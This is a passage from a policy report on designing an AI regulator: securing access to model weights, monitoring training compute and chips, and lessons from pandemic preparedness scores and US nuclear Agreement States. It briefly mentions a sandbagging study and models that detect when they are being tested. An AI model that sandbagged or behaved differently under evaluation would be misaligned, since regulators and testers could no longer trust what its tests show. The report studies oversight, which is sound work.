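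Even without model weights, an agency holds the kind of secrets these intruders took. A description of a universal jailbreak or a list of unpatched software flaws would fit in a single email. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations piece by three former officials and technology specialists, warns that a body with prerelease access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. An agency needs to protect its findings from the first test, whatever form of access it uses.

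### Does an agency have to be secure before it sees weights?

The case for this rule is strong when an agency wants its own copy of the weights. An extra copy adds risk even if the agency guards it better than the company does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 2% chance each year of having its weights stolen, and an agency with a copy has a 1% chance. The chance that somebody steals the model is then about 3% a year. If three governments each held a copy, it would be about 5%. An agency that collected copies from several companies could also lose all of them in one break-in.

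The agency should therefore have to match the company's security and also show that it needs its own copy of the weights to learn something it cannot learn another way. Testing on the company's computers instead removes most of the leak term from the earlier formula for a power's value, so it also removes most of the reason to delay.

Inspecting a model without holding a copy also has weaknesses, because the company could substitute a safer model, watch what the inspectors try, or cut off their access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, suggest that inspectors check a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, which changes if anyone alters the weights. This only partly prevents substitution. A company could still submit the wrong model in the first place, so inspectors would also need to compare the fingerprint with that of the released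 version. A law could penalise companies that interrupt a test.

Keeping the tests secret from the company is harder. Confidential computing could eventually let the agency run its own questions on the company's machines without either side seeing the other's secrets. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered this the most promising technical method but did not know whether it could handle the largest models. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues still thought such tools needed to become more efficient and easier to run. For now, the tools can offer more convincing protection against an inquisitive company or an ordinary thief than against a hostile state.

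Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site inspection but say it isn't currently feasible across borders, because governments may see foreign inspectors as spies and no international body oversees AI. This difficulty mainly affects Britain and the EU, whose agencies depend on models from American companies. The White House's request in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI suggests the difficulty is real. An American agency inspecting companies in California would not face it. The EU might partly overcome this difficulty by sending inspectors to a developer's European office with a secure link to the model.

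The security condition can therefore depend on the form of access:

| Form of access | What the agency has to protect | Condition before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, with or without safeguards | Logins and findings | Strong account security and a protected store for results |
| Internals and fine-tuning through an interface | Trade secrets as well | Vetted staff, a record of every request, and limits on what data they can extract |
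| Inspection on the premises | What inspectors see and remember | Vetting, confidentiality duties like those of nuclear inspectors, and a ban on personal devices |
| A copy held by the agency | The model itself | Defences against a state attacker, tested by outsiders, and a reason why lesser access will not do |

Anthropic's June framework takes a similar approach to independent evaluators. It would require anyone with privileged access to have security that matches the sensitivity of that access, and would forbid evaluators from copying or keeping confidential information. The evidence supports Anthropic on this point, though the company has an obvious interest in not sharing its weights.

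Vetting inspectors will not remove the risk from insiders, although Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may be the greater danger to its trade secrets. Rivals regularly try to hire these employees, who take what they know with them. An inspector could also join a rival, so a regulator would need rules about where its inspectors may work after they leave.

### What the EU can demand, and who holds weights

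The Commission gained its right of access to models under the AI Act in August 2026 without first having its own security tested. Companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act, according to the law firm WSGR.

Article 92 allows access through an API, the usual remote interface, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights. The wording might be broad enough to cover a copy of them, but Article 78 requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, protect it adequately, and delete it once they no longer need it. A company could reasonably respond to a demand for its weights by offering an interface or a visit instead. The Act requires the Commission to protect the data it obtains, but does not require it to prove that it can do so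 before requesting access.

The EU's code of practice for these models also calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and, for most evaluations, at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues try to define "appropriate" access. They would limit evaluators to simple queries for minor updates and low-risk models, and allow full study of the internals when a model's abilities jump or a release depends on the result. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including AISI, had about a week or less, which leaves little time to use deeper access well.

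There is no public record of AISI, the American centre or the AI Office holding the weights of a closed frontier model. AISI worked with the weights of Llama 3.3 in the sandbagging study, but Meta had already published them. The American centre's agreements permit testing in classified settings, but it is not clear from the public descriptions whether a company would bring its weights there or connect from its own servers.

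Other parts of government have come closer to holding model weights. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Los Alamos was a customer and had no power over the company. If a regulator ever needed a copy of a model's weights for secret tests, it could ask such a laboratory to hold them, and the laboratory would then have to meet the security condition.

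## Monitoring computing power

An agency that monitors the computing power companies use for training can find out about a frontier model before it exists, without access to the model or its weights. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn what a model can do only after its training, but the chips are expensive, easy to count and made by very few companies. Only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, which take months, and each does so once or twice a year.

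Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Belfield assumes that models will keep improving mainly because companies use more compute, and accepts that the case weakens if better algorithms make small training runs as productive as large ones, or if companies learn to spread a run over many sites. An agency can therefore use reports of large runs to decide which models to examine, but not to determine whether those models are dangerous.

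### Reports from developers

In the simplest form of monitoring, the developer tells the agency that it is planning a large training run, when it will start and how big it will be. The agency has to be able to check the size, which is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve, which is below 100% because they spend some of the time waiting for data. Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips for 30 days (about 2.59 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The total is about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so a small reduction in the number of chips, the running time or the utilisation can bring it below the threshold.

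| Change to the example | Total in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Utilisation of 35% | 0.91 × 10^25 | No |
| 28 days instead of 30 | 0.97 × 10^25 | No |
| 500 chips out of service | 0.98 × 10^25 | No |
| Peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic used by mistake | 2.07 × 10^25 | Yes |

Utilisation is the easiest number to misstate, because the company measures it and outsiders can't see it. The company also has to decide whether to count failed attempts and later fine-tuning. An agency can check the reported total with a rule of thumb for language models, which multiplies the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training text and then by six. For 100 billion weights and 17 trillion fragments, this gives about 1.02 × 10^25 operations. If the two totals differ widely, the agency can ask the company to explain the gap.

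These errors matter only near the threshold. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and thinks a run of 2 × 10^29 is possible by 2030. A company working near that scale would exceed the threshold even if its estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. Unreported runs are a bigger problem, because an agency that has only developers' own reports would learn of them only through a whistleblower, if at all.

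In October 2023, a US executive order required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP, describe how they protected the model weights, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He could do this without Congress because it had never written the threshold into law.

The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses a systemic risk, though the company can argue that its own does not. The American threshold was ten times higher, and the 10,000 chips in the example would have needed more than nine months to reach it. Neither government delayed the reporting requirement until an agency could check the reports.

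### Cloud providers and their customers

A developer that owns no chips can rent them from a cloud provider. The provider knows who is paying and how many chips they use, so it can check its customers' identities and report the largest customers. Because a customer may use a shell company or rent through a middleman, the agency then has to trace owners and payments across borders to establish who is behind each name.

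A customer can also split the work among providers. The company in the example could rent 2,500 chips from each of four providers. Each would see about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold, and only an agency with records from all four that identify the customer could calculate the total. Training one model across four providers is slow and difficult, which gives some protection for now.

The US government has started to use its export controls to require checks on cloud customers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control agency that suspended Fable 5, began to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, the conditions for these sales include customer identity checks and safeguards on remote access.

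Until a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the new rule's main test. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

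"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore applies to operations far smaller than a frontier training run, and it depends on how many chips customers can use, regardless of what they use them for.

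An inspector can count chips more easily than FLOPs, but other parts of the rule are hard to check. It adds together data centres that share work over a network, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to find out which ones do. It also depends on what the supplier knew, and proving that takes investigators and documents. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so officials outside BIS decided how much it would have to check.

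### Chip sales and locations

An agency can also track chips. Belfield would start by giving every advanced chip a unique number in a registry, then record each change of owner and audit a random sample. The agency would receive serial numbers, buyers and addresses, and would need to be able to visit an address to check that the chips are there. Smugglers can resell chips through several companies or move them after an inspection.

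BIS already makes such visits, called end-use checks, to foreign buyers of many sensitive American goods. Its experience is the best available evidence of what it would take to track chips. According to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*, the bureau's budget was $235 million in fiscal year 2026, at least fifteen times that of CAISSI, the American testing centre. Even so, the bureau says it is short of staff. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin".

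| BIS enforcement unit | 2026 fiscal year | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put the overseas staff at 12 officers in June 2025, so it has already roughly doubled if both figures count the same people. It is unclear whether 65 would be enough. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the congressional audit office, found that BIS had not made a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016 and could not show how it arrived at the staff numbers it requested. Still, BIS plausibly needs more people, at least in licensing, where applications rose 53% between 2013 and 2023 while the number of positions hardly changed.

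BIS's funding is not secure either. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had approved for the agency, or 10.5% of its budget according to senators quoted in Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. A cut like this could cause an agency that had met a capacity condition to fail it the next year through no fault of its own.

Two audits in 2026 found problems that more inspectors would not solve. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covered exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. BIS selected 642 of 9.35 million exports for a check after delivery, or about one in 14,600. Most of those exports had nothing to do with AI, so the ratio shows little about how well BIS monitors chips. A more worrying finding is that BIS lost track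 of checks it had chosen to make, and its managers learned of this from the auditors. Of the 99 checks still open, 23 had never taken place, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement of Russia* (2026) looked at how the bureau's staff chose and recorded their checks. Staff searched millions of shipping records by hand, often in spreadsheets. One specialist looked back 12 months and another up to five years. For 111 of the 157 checks that the auditors reviewed, the bureau's system lacked shipping records or other evidence. The bureau had no real way to measure whether its checks improved compliance.

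A 2020 audit had already found that BIS staff chose their targets inconsistently, and BIS agreed to write standard procedures. The auditors later found that the resulting guides explained only how to enter data. If a capacity condition had required written procedures, BIS could have met it without getting better at choosing targets.

BIS can punish violations when it has the evidence. Kessler reports that its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that its agents helped indict three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips. Yet former officials quoted in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) allege that the Commerce Department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. If they are right, part of the problem is a lack of will, which a larger budget would not fix.

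### Measurements at data centres and on chips

An agency could take its own measurements instead of relying on records. Electricity use is the cheapest to measure. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full power, not counting cooling and other equipment, so a meter reading could expose a site that had declared only 1,000, although it could not show what the chips were computing.

Belfield describes a more precise method, proposed by Shavit in 2023, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. Inspectors would also visit to check the chips for tampering and compare their findings with the data centre's usage reports.

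To detect secret training runs by monitoring chips, an agency needs a complete list of the chips, assurance that their reports are genuine, and a way to tell whether a busy chip is training a model. Identifying training is difficult because a chip may be just as busy answering customers' questions. The reports are hard to verify because a data centre's owner has access to every chip in the building, and today's secure chips offer no guarantee against physical tampering. An agency could try these methods with willing companies now, but it should not yet treat the absence of any sign of a secret run as proof that none took place.

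### Trade secrets and customers' activity

Companies have reason to object to this reporting. A rival that learns the size and date of a training run can estimate when to expect a new model and roughly how ambitious it is. Cloud records show which firms are buying computing power and how much, and customers may not want a government, or anyone who breaks into its computers, to know. A foreign customer might move to a provider in another country.

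The usual reply is that the agency can manage with less information. Belfield suggests anonymous usage reports, and the challenge method reveals nothing about a customer's work. Reporting only totals for each data centre would protect most small customers well, but it would do little for the largest developers, because everyone in the industry would recognise the only tenant of a huge site.

Totals also hide customers who spread their work across providers. If four providers reported only total usage, nobody could see that the same customer had rented 2,500 chips from each. A better compromise is for providers to keep detailed records, report totals, and name only very large customers. If they named anyone using more than 10^24 FLOP within a set period, that customer would have to split its work among at least eleven providers to avoid being named. The agency could ask for further details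 when it had a stated reason, such as a meter reading that did not match the declared number of chips.

### What a small agency can run at once

Reports from developers suit a small agency best. A few companies making one or two frontier runs a year would send perhaps ten or twenty reports, which a handful of engineers could check for consistency. Mistakes would do little harm, because a wrong estimate near the threshold means at worst some unnecessary paperwork or a missed report on one of the smaller models. The agency needs secure storage and a penalty for false reports, but there is little reason to withhold this power until it has proved its skill. Amodei wants government to be able to block dangerous training runs, which it can hardly do without knowing about them, so there is also reason to start reporting early.

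Reports on very large cloud customers could begin soon afterwards, since the providers would do most of the work. At first the agency would catch careless customers more often than determined ones, and it would need investigators before it could expose shell companies. A small agency could also manage a register of chips inside one country, but it shouldn't be expected to track them around the world, since BIS has trouble doing so even with a far larger budget and staff abroad.

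Belfield would tighten all these rules as models became more dangerous. Measurements on chips also require methods that work. An agency could test them by asking a cooperating data centre to hide a training run among its ordinary work, without telling the inspectors where or when. If the inspectors could not find it, a law that relied on their measurements would give false assurance.

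## Whether capacity scores predict performance: evidence from pandemic preparedness

If an agency can score well on a measure of capacity and then perform badly, a legislature that relies on the score will grant some powers too early. AI agencies are too few and too new to test any such measure. Pandemic preparedness offers a much larger test, because reviewers had scored nearly every country shortly before COVID-19.

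### How reviewers scored countries

The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 after the SARS outbreak, require 196 countries to maintain core capacities to detect, assess, report and respond to outbreaks and other health emergencies. Most countries missed the 2012 deadline for building these capacities. At first, each country reported on its own progress.

After the Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 in West Africa, the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review by outsiders. A country first scores itself. A team of foreign experts then visits for about a week, questions officials, and agrees the final scores with them. A score of 1 means no capacity, 2 limited, 3 developed, 4 demonstrated and 5 sustainable. *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation* covers 55 countries and 48 indicators, in areas such as laboratories and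 biosecurity. The median country scored below 4 on 43 of the indicators.

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index ranks countries from public information, without their cooperation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it in October 2019, scoring 195 countries out of 100. The average score was 40.2, and NTI warned in *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) that no country was fully prepared. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9 (CIDRAP, *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*).

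### What COVID-19 showed

Both measures did poorly in the first comparisons. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared them with deaths per million people up to July 2020. The two sets of scores agreed closely (a correlation of 0.82), but countries with higher scores tended, if anything, to have more deaths. Two groups of reviewers can evidently agree about which countries are ready and still predict performance poorly.

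These early comparisons were biased against the scores, however. Rich countries tend to have older people, who are much more likely to die of COVID-19, and to record deaths more completely. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues found that better-prepared countries kept more complete records of infections and deaths (*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, 2024). The results also depended on when deaths were counted. Goldschmidt found that among the larger EU countries and Britain, higher scores were associated with more deaths early on, had no association with deaths by the end of 2020, and were associated with fewer deaths by July 2021 (*The Global Health Security Index*, 2022).

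In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a study of 177 countries in The Lancet, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for age and poor records. They used estimates of infections and deaths between January 2020 and September 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research institute. They adjusted each country's infection rate for season, altitude, income, population density and probable earlier exposure to related viruses. They adjusted deaths per infection for age, income, body weight, smoking and several other factors. Then they compared the adjusted rates with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society, one at a time.

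Neither the GHS Index nor the Joint External Evaluation had a meaningful link with infections or with deaths per infection. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all had low scores but did well on both outcomes. Trust had a much stronger link with infections. The share of people who said that most others can be trusted explained 16.5% of the variation in infections between countries, and trust in government explained 7.4%. If trust was the cause, raising trust in others to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%.

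That is a large assumption, because the study was not designed to establish causes, and low trust between people goes with inequality and corruption, which could be causing some of the harm. But vaccination is a plausible mechanism, since among middle- and high-income countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more people.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached the opposite conclusion about the scores. They studied excess deaths, the number above what a country would expect in normal years, in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021. For each country they calculated:

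mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US COVID-19 death rate at each age × number of people of that age)

The denominator is the number of deaths the country would have had with American death rates at every age. A country with a young population and many deaths therefore gets a high ratio. Before this adjustment, higher GHS scores were associated with slightly more deaths (a correlation of 0.11, which could be chance), but after it they were associated with fewer (−0.39). After controlling for national income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, or about 12% of the world average of 1.79.

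### Why the two studies disagree

| | Bollyky and colleagues | Ledesma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 177 | 183 |
| Period | January 2020 to September 2021 | January 2020 to December 2021 |
| Outcome | Infections, and deaths per infection | Excess deaths, given the country's ages |
| Other adjustments | Income, climate, health and more | Income |
| Link with GHS scores | None of note | Higher scores, fewer deaths |

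*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, 2023) attributes the better result partly to counting excess deaths and adjusting for age. These methods explain why the result differs from those of the early studies, but not why it differs from that of the Lancet study, which also adjusted for age and under-reporting and used estimates from the same institute.

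Part of the explanation is probably the choice of outcome. Modest advantages in preventing infections and in treating them could each be too small to detect, yet add up to a visible difference in deaths. The method also matters, because Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income before they looked at the scores. Rich countries have higher scores, so this order attributes any shared benefit to income and tends to understate the effect of preparedness. However, they tested trust the same way and still found a link.

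Ledesma and colleagues' result also depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. When they replaced IHME's figures with those from WHO or The Economist, the link between the overall score and deaths disappeared. Those estimates rely more on reported deaths, which may make them less accurate for countries with poor records. But IHME fills gaps in the records with a model based on other facts about each country, so the model might have created some of the link. Several of the researchers work for NTI, which helps produce the index.

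Of the index's six categories, only the "risk environment" predicted deaths with all three sets of estimates. This category covers how well a government works, public confidence in it, inequality and infrastructure. The more technical categories, such as detecting and responding to outbreaks, did not predict deaths as consistently. Bollyky and colleagues found no link even for the risk environment, but both studies found that countries where people had more confidence in the government did better.

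A third study bears more directly on AI agencies because it compares countries within the same economic group. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, examined 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, countries with higher GHS scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was not statistically significant in most years. Smaller groups make any link harder to detect, but the scores may mostly have been separating rich countries from poorer ones. The US, the UK and the EU would all score well on such a measure, so it would be little use for deciding whether one of their agencies was ready for a particular power.

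Stoto and colleagues defend the scores by arguing that nobody designed them to predict deaths. Reviewers use them to find gaps, such as a missing laboratory, that a country and its donors can fill. Stoto and colleagues consider these capacities necessary for a good response but not enough to guarantee one. The scores may also predict deaths better in ordinary outbreaks. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) note in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* that earlier research linked higher scores to fewer deaths from infectious disease.

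This defence supports using a checklist to identify what an AI agency should improve, but not using the total score as a trigger for new powers, because a trigger has to predict performance. Adding up the scores is also a mistake if every item is necessary, since a high score for laboratories can hide a zero elsewhere.

### The American test kits

The United States fit that pattern in 2019, when it scored 100 for laboratory systems, 100 for emergency planning and 0 for exercising its plans, according to GHS Index's *United States*. A few months later its main public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), sent out a COVID-19 test that did not work.

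The CDC began shipping test kits to state and local laboratories on 6 February 2020. Within two days, several laboratories reported problems. One component of the kits was contaminated and another was probably badly designed. The CDC Advisory Committee to the Director's *Review of the Shortcomings of CDC's First COVID-19 Test* (2023) found that staff had first checked the kits with the wrong procedure. When they repeated the check correctly, one kit in three failed, but the CDC distributed the kits anyway. Nobody had clearly defined beforehand what result would count as a failure.

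For several weeks the CDC was the only laboratory in the country able to test for the virus, which was spreading largely undetected. By 3 March, 46 public health laboratories could use a corrected version of the test kit. Senior officials responsible for the laboratory work said they learned only months later that the original kits had failed the final check.

The CDC had plenty of expertise, but little of it was in the laboratory that led work on its first COVID-19 test kit. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), that laboratory normally had two or three scientists and a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year. It did research and had no written procedures for making kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. The CDC's influenza laboratory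 produced a test every year and had written procedures, but they were specific to influenza. Three laboratories shared the work on the COVID-19 kit without a common leader.

An AI agency could have a similar weakness. It might be excellent at testing models for known cyber abilities but unable to build a sound test for a new danger within three weeks. A count of its engineers would not reveal this, but a drill with an unfamiliar problem might.

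The Food and Drug Administration did not catch the fault either. It authorised the test on 4 February, one day after the CDC applied, using data from working kits that the CDC had made for its own use. The final check on the kits for other laboratories came later. An assessor could make the same mistake by judging an AI agency on a few evaluations that the agency had chosen.

The inspector general also credits the CDC with producing a working test within two months of the first reports of the outbreak. But according to the advisory committee's review, poor planning had already hampered the CDC's test for the Zika virus in 2015, and in January 2020 the agency still had no full plan for developing a test for a new pathogen.

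### The missing English test results

Britain's failure involved a much simpler task. On 2 October 2020 Public Health England, then the national public health agency, discovered that 15,841 positive tests from the previous eight days were missing from its daily figures. The government's statement to Parliament, *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, attributed the error to the automatic transfer of files from the laboratories. The agency had been using an old spreadsheet format with a limited number of rows, and lost the records that did not fit. The patients had received their results, but contact tracers had not, so many of the patients' close contacts continued their normal routines.

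By chance, the error delayed far more cases in some parts of England than in others, which let economists estimate the harm. In *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, Fetzer and Graeber found that infections and deaths later rose much more in areas with more delayed cases. They link the error to over 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 deaths, or about eight infections for each delayed case and roughly one death for every ten.

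The true figures could be quite different. Johns Hopkins NCRC's *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, a review of the study, notes that the economists could not see which patients' cases had been delayed and had to infer the delays in each area from reporting lags. A wider review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, rated the British evidence on contact tracing inconclusive. Twelve of its 13 studies were models. The other, probably Fetzer and Graeber's, was a natural experiment on a tracing failure. The reviewers did not think it suggested a benefit, although Fetzer and Graeber call their findings strong evidence that tracing works.

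Whatever the death toll, the laboratories and the tracers were both doing their jobs, and the failure was in passing results from one to the other. Separate scores for testing and tracing would have missed it. An inexpensive test could have found the fault by sending a realistic number of made-up results through the whole system and counting how many reached the tracers. An AI agency has similar handoffs, for instance between the tester who finds a dangerous ability and the official who can delay the release. Technology regulators have this problem too. The American export control bureau, for example, lost track of checks it had chosen to make.

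Drills help only if someone fixes the faults they reveal. The United States' score of zero for exercises was misleading, because the federal health department had run a large one, Crimson Contagion, in 2019. That exercise, which simulated a flu pandemic beginning in China, exposed confusion about which agency was in charge. Britain's Exercise Cygnus in 2016 had led to the conclusion that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. Ledesma and colleagues found no clear link between a country's score for exercises and its deaths. A better measure would be how well an agency performed in a drill and whether it had corrected the faults by the next one.

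### South Korea's wider powers after a failure

South Korea was one of the early successes against COVID-19 in 2020, partly because of changes it made after mishandling a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a related disease. That outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. The government at first refused to name the hospitals where MERS was spreading, so patients and visitors kept going to them. After the outbreak, parliament let health officials obtain infected people's phone locations, card payments and security camera footage, and required them to tell the public where patients had been. It also allowed quick approval of new tests in an emergency.

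In December 2019, South Korea's disease agency rehearsed its response to an imaginary new coronavirus brought home by a family that had visited China. South Korea approved a company's working test on 4 February 2020, the same day the United States authorised the CDC's faulty one. New infections in South Korea reached about 900 a day at the end of February and fell to around 100 by the middle of March without a national lockdown.

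Widespread masks, plentiful testing and other factors also contributed, so nobody can say how much the tracing powers achieved. But the order of events doesn't fit well with a simple capacity condition. Parliament gave more power to officials who had just failed, whereas a rule that made powers lapse after poor performance would have taken power away from them. The legislators seem to have concluded that the officials failed because they lacked information and speed as well as competence. Similarly, if an AI agency missed a dangerous model because a company had withheld documents, taking away the agency's right to demand documents would make another failure more likely.

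South Korean officials were skilled at collecting data under their new powers, but they did not always use it with good judgment. In early 2020 they published patients' movements in such detail, often with age and sex, that neighbours and strangers could identify the patients. The country's human rights commission objected in March, and the disease agency told local governments to publish less.

### Singapore's broken promise

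Singapore prevented infections and deaths better than most countries, by Bollyky and colleagues' estimates, but damaged the trust its contact tracing relied on. In March 2020 it launched TraceTogether, an app that recorded which users had been near each other. Ministers said the government would use the data only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents had joined, a minister told Parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations under ordinary criminal procedure law. The police had already done so in a murder case.

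The government admitted that it should have made this clear earlier. In February, Parliament limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime, such as murder and terrorism, and made other misuse a crime. The episode does not seem to have ruined the programme. But high use does not prove that people still trusted it, because the government was also making the app or a similar device a condition of entry to many public places.

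The promise failed because another law overrode it. An AI agency could have the same problem if it promised developers it would use their unreleased models only for safety tests, but prosecutors, intelligence agencies or trade officials could demand the results under other laws. The Commerce Department used export controls to stop Fable 5, which shows how readily a government can use a different law. Limits on use therefore have to bind the whole government and be in place before the agency collects anything.

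Trust is part of institutional capacity because a distrusted agency gets worse information and less cooperation, as the American bank supervisor reportedly found after its email breach. Companies' approval of an AI regulator is a poor measure of this trust, since they might prefer a lenient one. A better test would be whether the agency has kept its promises about confidential material, published unwelcome findings, and treated the government's friends and critics alike.

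### Where an AI agency differs from a health system

Pandemic control depended on millions of people wearing masks, staying at home and accepting vaccines. An AI agency deals mostly with a few companies, which it can inspect and fine, so public trust probably matters less to its daily work than the Lancet figures suggest. The agency would still need that trust when defending an unpopular decision to hold back a useful model.

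A country's death toll also depended heavily on factors its health agency could not control, such as the age of its people. An AI agency's core skills are easier to isolate. Assessors can test them directly, for instance by checking whether the agency finds planted flaws, and would not need to compare 177 countries to interpret the result.

A regulator's willingness to act is harder to test. Stoto and colleagues argue that countries cannot hold one another accountable for having good political leaders, which is one reason preparedness scores largely leave leadership out. A legislature has more influence over its own agency. It can protect the director from dismissal and require the agency to publish its findings. Reviewers from other countries' regulators can question whether those protections work in practice.

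The results of any test will also go out of date faster than in pandemic preparedness. Unlike viruses, companies can learn what an agency looks for, and some models can detect when they are being tested. An agency that found every planted flaw in January might miss several in a new kind of model by autumn.

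## Granting authority after a review: evidence from nuclear regulation

Since 1959, part of American nuclear law has made regulatory authority conditional on capacity. That year Congress added Section 274 to the Atomic Energy Act, according to Kock's *NRC & Agreement States*. It allows the federal regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to hand its authority over certain radioactive materials to a state. The state must first show that its programme is adequate to protect public health and compatible with the federal one. Until then the NRC regulates the materials itself, and it can take the authority back if the state's programme deteriorates.

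### How a state qualifies

Most of the materials are radioactive sources for hospitals, universities and industry. They also include amounts of uranium and plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction. The NRC always keeps control of nuclear power plants, where the worst accidents could happen, and of imports, exports and high-level waste. A state can ask for authority over some of the remaining categories and add others later.

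The process typically takes about four years, according to the NRC. The governor first writes to announce the state's intention. The state then adopts rules, trains its staff and submits a draft application. Once the governor certifies that the programme is adequate, the NRC takes about a year to check it and invites public comments for 30 days before the commissioners decide.

Indiana became the 41st Agreement State when it signed its agreement on 24 September 2026 (Newsroom America, *Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight*, 2026). The NRC's staff had compared its programme with 28 criteria, summarised in the NRC's *State of Indiana* (2026). The state planned to have the equivalent of four full-time professionals for 213 licences. All the staff had a relevant degree or equivalent experience, and supervisors had worked in radiation protection for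 at least five years. Staff had also accompanied NRC inspectors in Indiana and trained with the NRC's licensing staff. They could therefore practise on real cases while the NRC still made the decisions, instead of having to learn everything after Indiana took over.

The NRC found that several state rules did not fully match its own but accepted a promise to correct them. It published only a summary of its draft assessment, which made its judgment harder for outsiders to check. Cassel (2026) notes in *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* that the NRC is also rewriting its radiation safety rules, and Indiana will have to update its own to stay compatible.

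### Reviews after the handover

A team from the NRC and other states normally reviews each programme every four years. The reviewers examine staffing and training, whether inspections happen on time, and the quality of inspections, licensing and responses to incidents. They read case files and watch inspectors at work. A board of senior NRC managers and a state representative then discusses the findings in public, and its chair decides the rating.

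*Management Review Board Recommendation of Probation for the Mississippi Agreement State Program* (Dorman, 2022) describes how the consequences increase in steps. In the table, "weak" means that the NRC calls an area satisfactory but in need of improvement.

| Step | Usual trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Two weak areas | More contact with the NRC |
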